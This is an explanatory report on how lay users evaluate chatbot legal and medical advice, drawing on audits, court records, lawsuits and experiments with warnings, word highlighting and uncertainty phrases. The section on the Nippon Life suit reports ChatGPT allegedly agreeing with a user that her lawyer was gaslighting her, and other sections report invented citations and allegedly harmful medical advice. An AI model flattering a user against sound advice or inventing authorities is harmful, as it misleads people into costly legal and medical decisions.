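| Perplexity | 15.0% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 31.7% | 50% |

The three systems were right 80 to 100 percent of the time on basic questions about forming a contract. John and colleagues suspect that decades of judgments under the old rules outweigh the newer law in the models' training data. This is a hypothesis, because they could not look inside the models. The mistake about the logo probably has a similar cause, since a popular half-truth is more common than the legal definition. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, but that did not solve the problem.

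Ten cases are too few to rank the systems. The prompt also told each system to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated its confidence. A lay user who demands a straight answer may have a similar effect.

These tests give the model a complete set of facts, and the Colombian one also lists the possible answers, but real users provide neither. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. They took 65 court cases in which someone without a license had given legal advice, rewrote each victim's situation as a first-person account, and asked 23 models for help.

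In 58.4 percent of nearly 27,000 responses, the model did something that courts reserve for lawyers, such as applying the law to the user's own situation. That figure includes correct advice, so it isn't an error rate. Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations in their own field and found advice that was incomplete, misleading or dangerous. They emphasized the model's failure to ask for essential facts more than its invented citations. In immigration cases, some of the steps it suggested would have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

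Escher and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with lawyers or with having no help. Their reviewers were attorneys, whose profession competes with chatbots, and Goldman tells novices to consider that kind of interest. This doesn't make the attorneys wrong, and few other people could have spotted these faults.

Newer models give legal advice more readily and recommend a lawyer less often. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its chatbot to avoid giving specific legal advice and to suggest asking a lawyer. In the 2026 version, the company compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial advisor. In the audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5 (2026). A user of the older model was more likely to be referred to a lawyer and so get a second opinion.

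### Questions about copyright

Several tests measure what models know about intellectual property, but they concentrate on professional knowledge. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes PatentEval, which tests the drafting of patents, and IPEval, which uses questions from patent bar exams. MoZIP is closer to what a shop owner might ask, because part of it comes from the frequently asked questions on official websites. *IPBench* (2025) is another test in this field. All of these tests measure the model's performance, not whether a lay user would notice its mistakes.

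The test most relevant to the shop owner is also the least formal. In 2024, Plagiarism Today's *Grading Google’s AI on Copyright Questions* put five basic questions to Google's AI search summaries. The author, who writes about copyright but is not a lawyer, gave the answers an A, a B, a C, a D and an F.

The answer that received an F was about the benefits of registering a copyright. It wrongly listed the sole right to reproduce a work, which creators have as soon as they create it. It also left out real benefits, such as eligibility for statutory damages and attorney's fees. An explanation of fair use, the rule that permits some copying, omitted the four factors that courts weigh. A third answer left out part of a statute. Three of the five answers therefore had an omission like the one in the reply about the logo.

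Five answers from a retired system, marked by one grader, are not evidence of current error rates, but the finding about sources is more likely to still hold. The best answer came almost entirely from the Copyright Office's pages, which also had the correct information for some of the questions the AI got wrong. A person who went straight to those pages would have done better than one who read the AI's summary.

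### What makes law hard to check, and what makes it easier

A legal answer can be correct in one place and wrong in another. Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about a worker who shouts "I resign" during an argument and leaves the building. The question named no state or country, and the model began its reply by saying it assumed the worker was in California. This was useful because a worker elsewhere could correct the assumption. An answer that left the assumption unstated would look just as complete.

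Legal rules also have exceptions that apply only under certain conditions. The lawyer's answer about the fence depended on its height, whether the property was in a conservation area and whether the building was listed. A user who doesn't know that these facts matter won't mention them, and the attorneys in the audit found that chatbots often fail to ask. The user may therefore get an answer that is correct for the question she asked but doesn't apply to her situation.

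Mistakes in legal advice also tend to come to light late, which makes them hard to learn from. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered invented citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, or careful students may find more invented citations. Law students work with citations constantly, but someone with one legal problem has few chances to learn from such mistakes and may first hear of one from a judge.

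In other respects the law is easier to check than many subjects. The shop owner can read the same statute that binds a judge, while a historical claim or a medical diagnosis has no such official text. Public bodies also write guides for people without training, such as the Copyright Office's circular. Where no guide exists, or where the user can't tell which facts matter, a legal clinic or legal aid organization can provide a person who knows what to ask, an ability the chatbots in the audit lacked. Chatbots sometimes recommend such help. In Schneiders's experiments, when a tenant asked about a landlord who had gone back on a promise to allow a dog, GPT-4o's answer recommended housing charities such as Shelter.

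Citations to court decisions are even easier to check, at least in part. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 court-documented errors. Invented citations made up 53 percent, false quotations from judges 20 percent, and misdescriptions of real cases 26 percent. A lay user could detect an invented case by searching a public database of decisions, and a false quotation by searching the decision for the words, but would need to understand the decision to recognize a misdescription. On these figures, nearly three quarters of the documented errors were detectable without legal knowledge.

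That share is probably lower among legal errors in general, because the errors that are easiest to detect are also the easiest for courts to document. But many people who filed these documents evidently skipped a check they could have made.

### What happens in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false material from AI. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin doesn't think that is many, all things considered. For comparison, U.S. federal district courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

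The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. He credits better models and tools. Some of the latest drop may be due to a delay in finding recent decisions. The database includes only errors that a court noticed, so it can't show whether other kinds of error, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, are becoming less common too.

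People without lawyers account for 60 percent of the U.S. cases in the analysis that Legal Reader describes. In Australia they account for 81 percent of 295 cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, although that count comes from a different database and includes other misuses of AI. Most of the remaining cases presumably involve lawyers, who know how to look up a decision and could lose their licenses. Legal knowledge therefore does not ensure that people check a chatbot's answers, just as training did not ensure that pilots looked at their instruments.

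Monetary penalties for lay users seem to be rare. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports, using Charlotin's data, that at least 24 people representing themselves in U.S. courts had received one by March 2026. The larger risk may be bringing a hopeless case. In Australia, a former Aldi employee relied on AI-generated arguments in an unfair dismissal claim. The tribunal ordered him to pay A$1,230 in costs because he should have realized that the claim would fail.

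Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million U.S. federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer rose from a long-standing level of about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, outcomes for people without lawyers barely changed. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of these cases before AI became widespread and 63 percent afterwards, while settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent. Self-represented people won fewer than 1 percent of the cases in both periods.

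The tools may still help some people even if the success rate is flat. For every 100 civil cases, these rates imply that dismissals of self-represented cases rose from 6.6 before the change to 10.6 after it, and settlements from 2.2 to 3.9. If the additional self-represented people would otherwise not have gone to court, then for every five of them whose cases were dismissed, about two reached a settlement they would not have had. If they would otherwise have hired lawyers, the comparison looks much worse for the chatbots. The figures don't show which is true, or how much the settlements were worth after costs.

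In *Artificial Access to Justice*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints with signs of AI writing, and dismissed them earlier. The AI may be at fault. But people with claims too weak for any lawyer to accept may also be the most likely to use a chatbot, in which case their complaints would have failed anyway.

### An insurer's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026 the U.S. arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a woman's reliance on ChatGPT. The account below comes from the insurer's complaint, as reported in National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026).

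Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, signing a release that gave up any further claims. A year later she regretted it and asked her lawyer about errors in the settlement. He replied that there were none and that the release prevented her from reopening the case. She allegedly uploaded this correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly said she was, and she fired her lawyers. She then used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case and to pursue a new lawsuit. A federal court denied the motion in February 2025. Nippon Life attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, including one that cited a nonexistent case.

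If this account is accurate, a lawyer who knew her case had given Dela Torre an independent answer, but she did not accept it. The court's ruling suggests that the lawyer was right. The question she allegedly asked also made her more likely to reject his answer. She asked how her lawyer had treated her, and a model inclined to agree with its user could answer yes without addressing whether a release is binding.

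Nippon Life wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026). The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practicing law without a license. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon Life replies that a company is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), so the allegations remain unproven.

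The plaintiff is the company on the other side of the dispute, so a victory would not compensate the user. A client whose lawyer gives negligent advice can sue for malpractice. Escher and colleagues point out that non-lawyers generally don't carry this liability, because they have no lawyer-client relationship with the person they advise. Whatever the court decides about OpenAI, a lay user who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer should expect to bear the loss.

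### Medical advice

Lay users seem to judge medical answers no better than legal ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors on an online health platform and the rest from a language model. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy.

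Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as inclined to follow them, even where the advice was potentially harmful. This experiment, unlike Schneiders's, included a judgment of accuracy, so it shows people approving of bad advice. But it measured only what participants said they would do after reading a finished answer.

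A real patient has to describe her symptoms first, and this matters a great deal. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

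| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models evidently had most of the medical knowledge needed to identify the conditions, but most of it did not appear in the final answers.

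People missed some correct answers because they described the symptoms incompletely, but they missed more after the models had replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition considerably more often than participants named one, usually alongside other suggestions that were wrong. In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

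The puzzle experiments mostly showed people accepting wrong answers. Bean's participants also failed to pick out right ones, and greater suspicion would not have helped them do that. Their difficulty matches what the attorneys saw in the legal conversations, where neither the user nor the chatbot brought out the facts the answer depended on.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher score on medical exams would not by itself show this, since the old models already did well when they received the whole scenario at once. Physicians can also follow faulty advice from chatbots, but they know which symptoms to report.

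Some recent lawsuits allege much worse outcomes. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. These are accusations, and they can't show how often such harm occurs.

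### Compared with no advice at all

Many people who consult a chatbot about the law can't afford a lawyer, so some scholars want to relax the rules on who may give legal advice. Escher and colleagues favor enforcing the rules, but they cite research that also supports critics. In that research, lawyers filed complaints about unlicensed advice more often than consumers did, and most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. A chatbot that gives poor advice may not be replacing anything better, since people without lawyers did badly before chatbots existed. They lost 96 percent of the federal cases they brought between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited by ABA Journal.

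Escher and colleagues consider it unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than having no help. Bean's study comes close to testing this for medicine. Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group, but the control group also had help because its members could use a search engine.

How much right advice can help a person and wrong advice can hurt her depends on what she would do otherwise. If wrong advice does L times as much harm as right advice does good, following it helps her on average only if the probability that it is right is again above L/(1 + L).

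Suppose a tenant receives a court summons over an eviction and, without advice, would ignore it and lose automatically. Right advice is worth $5,000 to her, and wrong advice would cost her another $500 in fees and wasted time. L is then 0.1 and the threshold is about 9 percent, so even a mediocre chatbot is worth following if she has no one else to ask.

Suppose someone has a valid settlement and wonders whether to reopen it. If success would bring him $5,000 and failure would cost him $20,000, L is 4 and the threshold is 80 percent. A patient whose epilepsy is under control could die if she changes her dose, and no chatbot is accurate enough to justify that change on its advice alone. Doing nothing is fairly safe in both cases, so wrong advice can do most of its damage by persuading people to act.

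The threshold for the settlement should be compared with how often the advice is right after a lay user has described her own case and interpreted the reply. The best models in the Colombian test scored more than 85 percent, which would seem to clear the threshold, but that test used complete questions with a list of answers. In Bean's experiment, people with chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone.

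Lay users can usually get advice elsewhere. The tenant can take the summons to a legal clinic, the patient can call her doctor's office or a pharmacist before she changes a dose, and the shop owner can read the circular. Without the chatbot, the shop owner might have gone on assuming that she owned the logo, so the wrong reply mainly removed the doubt that had made her ask.

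## Which warnings, displays and habits help

Something on the screen might have made the shop owner doubt the answer again. The developer could add a warning, mark the least reliable words in the reply, or train the model to begin with "I'm not sure" when it is unsure. The interface could make her think before it shows an answer, or someone could teach her beforehand how chatbots go wrong. Almost any of these measures will make her accept fewer wrong answers if it makes her wary enough, but a good one does so without also making her reject more right answers.

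Many aids lower both kinds of acceptance, so it helps to know when the trade pays. Suppose a share e of a model's answers is wrong, and L is again the harm of accepting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of accepting a right one. An aid that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by W percentage points, and of right answers by R points, does more good than harm if

e × L × W > (1 − e) × R

If the model is wrong 20 percent of the time and L is 1, an aid does more good than harm only if W is more than four times R. At the same error rate, when someone is selling a business and L is 9, the aid is still worthwhile if W is only half of R. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time and L is 1, W has to be more than 19 times R. As models improve, aids that only make people warier therefore become harder to justify for everyday questions. Most experiments on these aids use advice that is wrong about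 half the time, which makes wariness look more useful than it would be with a current chatbot.

### General warnings

The simplest aid is a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't see it.

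The title overstates this evidence. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was never clearly wrong, and the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject errors. The students also took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them take less. The result is imprecise too, and doesn't rule out that the warning more than halved the odds that a student would change a diagnosis, or that it more than doubled them.

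The on-screen warnings in Liao and Sundar's experiment and in the flight simulator also made no difference. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. They cite a study by Spearing and colleagues in which countermeasures made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims an AI had written.

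Some warnings are disappearing anyway. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher on the study of trust in medical advice, suggests that companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win more trust as they compete for users. If general warnings do as little as the evidence suggests, users may not lose much. But "I'm not a doctor" is more useful than "can make mistakes" because it at least indicates whom to ask instead.

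### Three versions of the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids on the same questions and measured reliance on both right and wrong advice. They recruited 400 people in the United States, who each answered two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice for every question. Some people saw it unchanged, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

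- The disclaimer version ended with a sentence reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not know their full situation.
- The highlighted version had red or pink shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The implied version left out the answer itself. People had to work out which option the argument supported, or do the last step of the calculation.

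The table shows how often people took advice that differed from their own first answer. For the jars, "right" advice was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and taking the advice means moving more than halfway toward it. The d' values, calculated from these rates, measure how well people told right advice from wrong.

| Version | Logic, took right advice | Logic, took wrong advice | d' | Jars, took right advice | Jars, took wrong advice | d' |
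|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | 80% | 61% | 0.6 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | 74% | 53% | 0.6 |
| Highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 80% | 58% | 0.6 |
| Implied | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 0.0 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer led people to take less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice. It may have worked better than the warning in Kıyak's trial because it was part of the answer and gave a reason for doubt. The result may also have been due to chance, since Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how appropriately people relied on the advice and only this one reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). With the jars, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer.

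Highlighting and implied answers mostly made people warier on the logic questions. Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, though the drop for right advice could be due to chance. If the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, highlighting helps overall only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Implied answers reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8, so at the same error rate they help overall when the harm is more than about 1.7 times the good.

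With the jars, the implied version did more harm than good, since it reduced acceptance of good advice more than twice as much as acceptance of bad advice. Many people apparently decided that finishing the arithmetic wasn't worth the trouble and kept their own guess. Bo and colleagues report the drop from 80 to 45 percent as not statistically significant, which is odd for one that large. But when they counted any movement toward the advice as acceptance, acceptance of good advice clearly fell, from 91 to 67 percent.

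People could not rely on their own confidence either. On the logic questions, across all four versions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had decided correctly. They got 36 percent of answers right before the advice and 46 percent with it. They would have got 62 percent right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

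### Marking the doubtful words

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from highlighting. In their first experiment, which showed the problem highlighting had to fix, they asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery business and choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others a tool built on GPT-3.5.

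The model did well on the first four comparisons, and its users were about as accurate as people with the search engine (95 and 92 percent) and took half as long. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down. On that pair, 93 percent of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the model.

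On that comparison, all 27 people who ended up with a wrong reply from the model chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who ended up with a right reply chose the right one. Nobody asked again after a wrong reply. People who used the model rated its results as reliable as search engine users rated theirs.

The two groups worded their queries differently. Most of those who got the wrong reply had pasted in the whole question. Those who got the right reply from a single query tended to put it in their own words, and all 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate information. The tool always gave the same reply to the same query, so the wording mattered. It was a 2023 model with one particular weakness, but asking for one fact at a time takes little effort. The shop owner could ask what "work made for hire" requires, then whether a shop's logo can qualify, and then who owns hers.

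In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw its replies in plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 percent or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green. On the comparison designed to produce an error, 26 percent chose correctly with plain text, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with both colors. On the two easy comparisons, the three groups did about equally well.

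Color cut the rate of wrong choices from 74 percent to between 42 and 47 percent, without visibly hurting choices when the model was right. It worked by prompting people to ask again when the reply was likely to be wrong. Among people who had put the whole comparison into one query, 15 of 31 in the color groups followed up in that case, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous comparison, when the reply was likely to be right. With plain text, 2 of 19 followed up at all.

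The researchers made the colors useful by giving the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last comparison. Red therefore marked a real error, and asking again produced the right number. The experiment shows how much highlighting can help when the model's uncertainty matches its errors and one more query gives a better answer, and more than four in ten people still chose wrongly under these conditions.

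*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing people GPT-4o-mini's actual uncertainty. The study gave eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers, to 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. The model had answered half of the questions wrongly. Participants could open the model's links or search the web. Some saw no measure of uncertainty, and the rest saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The d' values are calculated from the agreement rates.

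| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.9 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.6 |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.9 |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.0 |

None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. Shading on words raised agreement with the model by about 6 points, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram with scores for reasoning steps was meant to show people where to check, but it left agreement unchanged and discouraged checking. People who saw it opened links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information.

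Showing people the same kind of word probability helped in Spatharioti's experiment, made people warier in Bo's and made them more trusting in Villavicencio's. The results probably differ because a word's probability is not the probability that the claim is true. A model may give "large" a low probability in a correct sentence because "big" would fit equally well, and it may give high probabilities to the words of a popular falsehood. Word probabilities are more useful for a number in a product comparison, where uncertainty about the word is close to uncertainty about the fact.

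The reply about the logo is a hard case for a display that shades words by their probability. The model would probably assign a high probability to "work made for hire" because that is the expected phrase there. The error is that the reply leaves out two conditions, and a display can only shade words that appear in the reply.

### "I'm not sure"

A phrase such as "I'm not sure" applies to the whole answer, so it can also make people wonder whether something has been left out. People also pay attention to the exact wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 percent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88 percent for "I'm sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's".

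Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their method from a 2024 experiment that tested expressions of uncertainty together with wrong answers. In that experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. For some people, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, a random half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

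People who saw answers with first-person phrases answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for those who saw the same answers without any added phrase. Impersonal phrases had no reliable effect on overall accuracy.

| Phrase | Accepted right answers, without and with the phrase | Accepted wrong answers, without and with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% and 89% | 56% and 48% |
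| Impersonal | 95% and 83% | 67% and 52% |

Both phrases lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, even though they appeared at random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. The first-person phrase led people to do their own web searches more often, for a reported 34 percent of answers with the phrase and 23 percent of those without, and people could find out from these searches which answers were wrong.

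Even with the remedy, people did worse than those who never saw an AI answer, who got 74 percent right. People without AI answers drew on their own web searches for 93 percent of their answers, compared with 19 percent for people who saw the AI's answers without any expression of doubt. People would probably do better with the AI than without it if it were right far more than half the time.

Showing a phrase of doubt on random answers is a poor use of people's time, and it works best where they can look things up. The phrase would help much more if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Suppose it lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points when an answer is wrong and 12 when it is right, roughly as the impersonal phrase did. If it appears on a random half of all answers, acceptance falls by 7.5 points for wrong answers and about 6 for right ones. With a model that is wrong 20 percent of the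 time, the phrase helps on balance only when L, the harm of accepting a wrong answer relative to that of rejecting a right one, is above about 3. If the phrase instead appears on 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, acceptance falls by 9 points for wrong answers and 1.2 for right ones, and the phrase helps on balance even when L is 1.

The remedy therefore depends on the model having some usable signal of its own errors, such as the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. This signal is probably weakest for popular misconceptions, where a model can be wrong without any internal sign of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current measures of a model's uncertainty often still indicate too much confidence in wrong answers. A shop owner whose chatbot sometimes expresses uncertainty might even trust the logo answer more because it includes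 no such warning.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step to an interface that makes people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the idea that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. If so, better explanations won't help much, because people who follow such rules hardly examine the explanations, but interrupting people so that they stop and think might help.

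In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues designed three "cognitive forcing" steps, meant to make people think about an AI's advice. They tested the steps on decisions about nutrition, in which some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. People overrelied on the AI less with these steps than with simple explanations, but they were also less satisfied. The steps helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Such steps may therefore be least useful to the people who are least likely to think carefully about the advice on their own.

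Lower overreliance meets only half of the standard. Bo and colleagues later tested the same idea with a language model that implied its answers. People followed somewhat less of the right advice when they had to draw a conclusion from an argument, and much less when they had to finish a calculation. Bo and colleagues suggest that people won't engage with an aid that takes more effort than the task itself. All three of their altered versions also made the advice seem less helpful. A company that competes for users has little reason to add such steps to a chatbot, but a hospital or law firm can require them.

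Another form of cognitive forcing is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Everyone in Bo's experiment and Kıyak's trial did this. The medical students in Kıyak's trial changed their answers about 15 percent of the time when the advice disagreed with them, while Bo's participants switched to unaltered wrong advice on the logic questions 56 percent of the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but knowledge may explain part of the gap. The students had studied medicine for years, while the first answers of Bo's participants were not much better than guesses. Committing first protects people best if they have good reasons for their first answer.

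The shop owner's only reason is that she paid, but she could still write "I own it, because I paid for it" before she asks the chatbot. If the reply gives the same reason, she may notice that it has repeated her guess without adding evidence. No study described here has tested this, but it is free and she can do it without a developer's help. In the recordings by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, people who caught more errors had similar habits.

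### Teaching people how chatbots fail

A course can cover far more than a warning can. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one randomly chosen group, while the other group's suggestions contained no errors. About 70 percent of each group consulted the model, and the physicians who got flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

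Twenty hours of teaching, on top of a medical degree, did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. The program may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done even worse, and the trial included none for comparison. Testing a course by the standard used here would require giving both right and wrong advice to trained and untrained people. If all the advice were wrong, a course that simply taught people to distrust chatbots would look like a success.

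More specific teaching has better support. In Skitka's second flight experiment, students made fewer errors of commission after hearing how such errors happen. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who were told where an AI system tends to fail became better at verifying errors and relied on the system more appropriately in all three subject areas tested.

A warning that "chatbots tend to leave conditions out of legal rules" would be more useful to the shop owner than "chatbots make mistakes", because she would know what to look for. But someone first has to find out where a model fails, and the warning may be out of date when the next version appears. A warning that is too broad, such as "chatbots are bad at law", would also give her reason to doubt the right answer about the logo as well as the wrong one.

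Practice with immediate correction may teach people more than a lecture. In Shaw and Nave's third study, payment and feedback together made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but no less likely to accept right advice. Employers can build such exercises from questions with known answers. Lay users would need to pick a subject where they can look up the answers afterwards.

### What the law requires

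Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to supply them in a form that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and law enforcement.

This duty depends on an organization using the system and assigning someone to oversee it. That person could be a recruiter who reviews an AI system's ranking of job applicants. Nobody has appointed a private person who asks a general chatbot about a logo, an eviction or a rash to oversee it, and her question does not make the chatbot a high-risk system.

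Article 50 is more relevant to the shop owner because it covers transparency toward users. Blanchard and colleagues describe it as requiring that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. But she already knows that she is talking to a chatbot, and a label saying so can't show her that two conditions are missing.

That leaves most of the choice to developers, and to employers when people use chatbots at work. The table gives changes in percentage points, compared with people in the same experiment who did not have the aid. The row for "I'm not sure" instead compares answers with and without the phrase.

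| Intervention | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers | Effect on acceptance of right answers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Kıyak and colleagues) | Not tested; no detectable change in advice-taking | Not tested | Developer |
| Disclaimer in the answer (Bo and colleagues) | −12 on logic, −8 on jars | +5 on logic, −6 on jars | Developer |
| Shading on low-probability words (Bo and colleagues) | −18 on logic, −3 on jars | −14 on logic, 0 on jars | Developer |
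| Shading on words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +6 | +6 | Developer |
| Color on doubtful numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | −27 to −32 | No visible change | Developer |
| "I'm not sure", placed at random | −8 | −3 | Developer |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | −10 | +6 | Developer to supply them, user to open them |
| Answer only implied (Bo and colleagues) | −19 on logic, −16 on jars | −8 on logic, −35 on jars | Developer or employer |
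| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | −22 | +5 | Employer |
| 20 hours of AI literacy (NEJM Clinician) | Unknown, since everyone had the training | Unknown | Employer or user |
| Asking for one fact at a time (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Not tested; fewer wrong replies to accept | Not tested | User |
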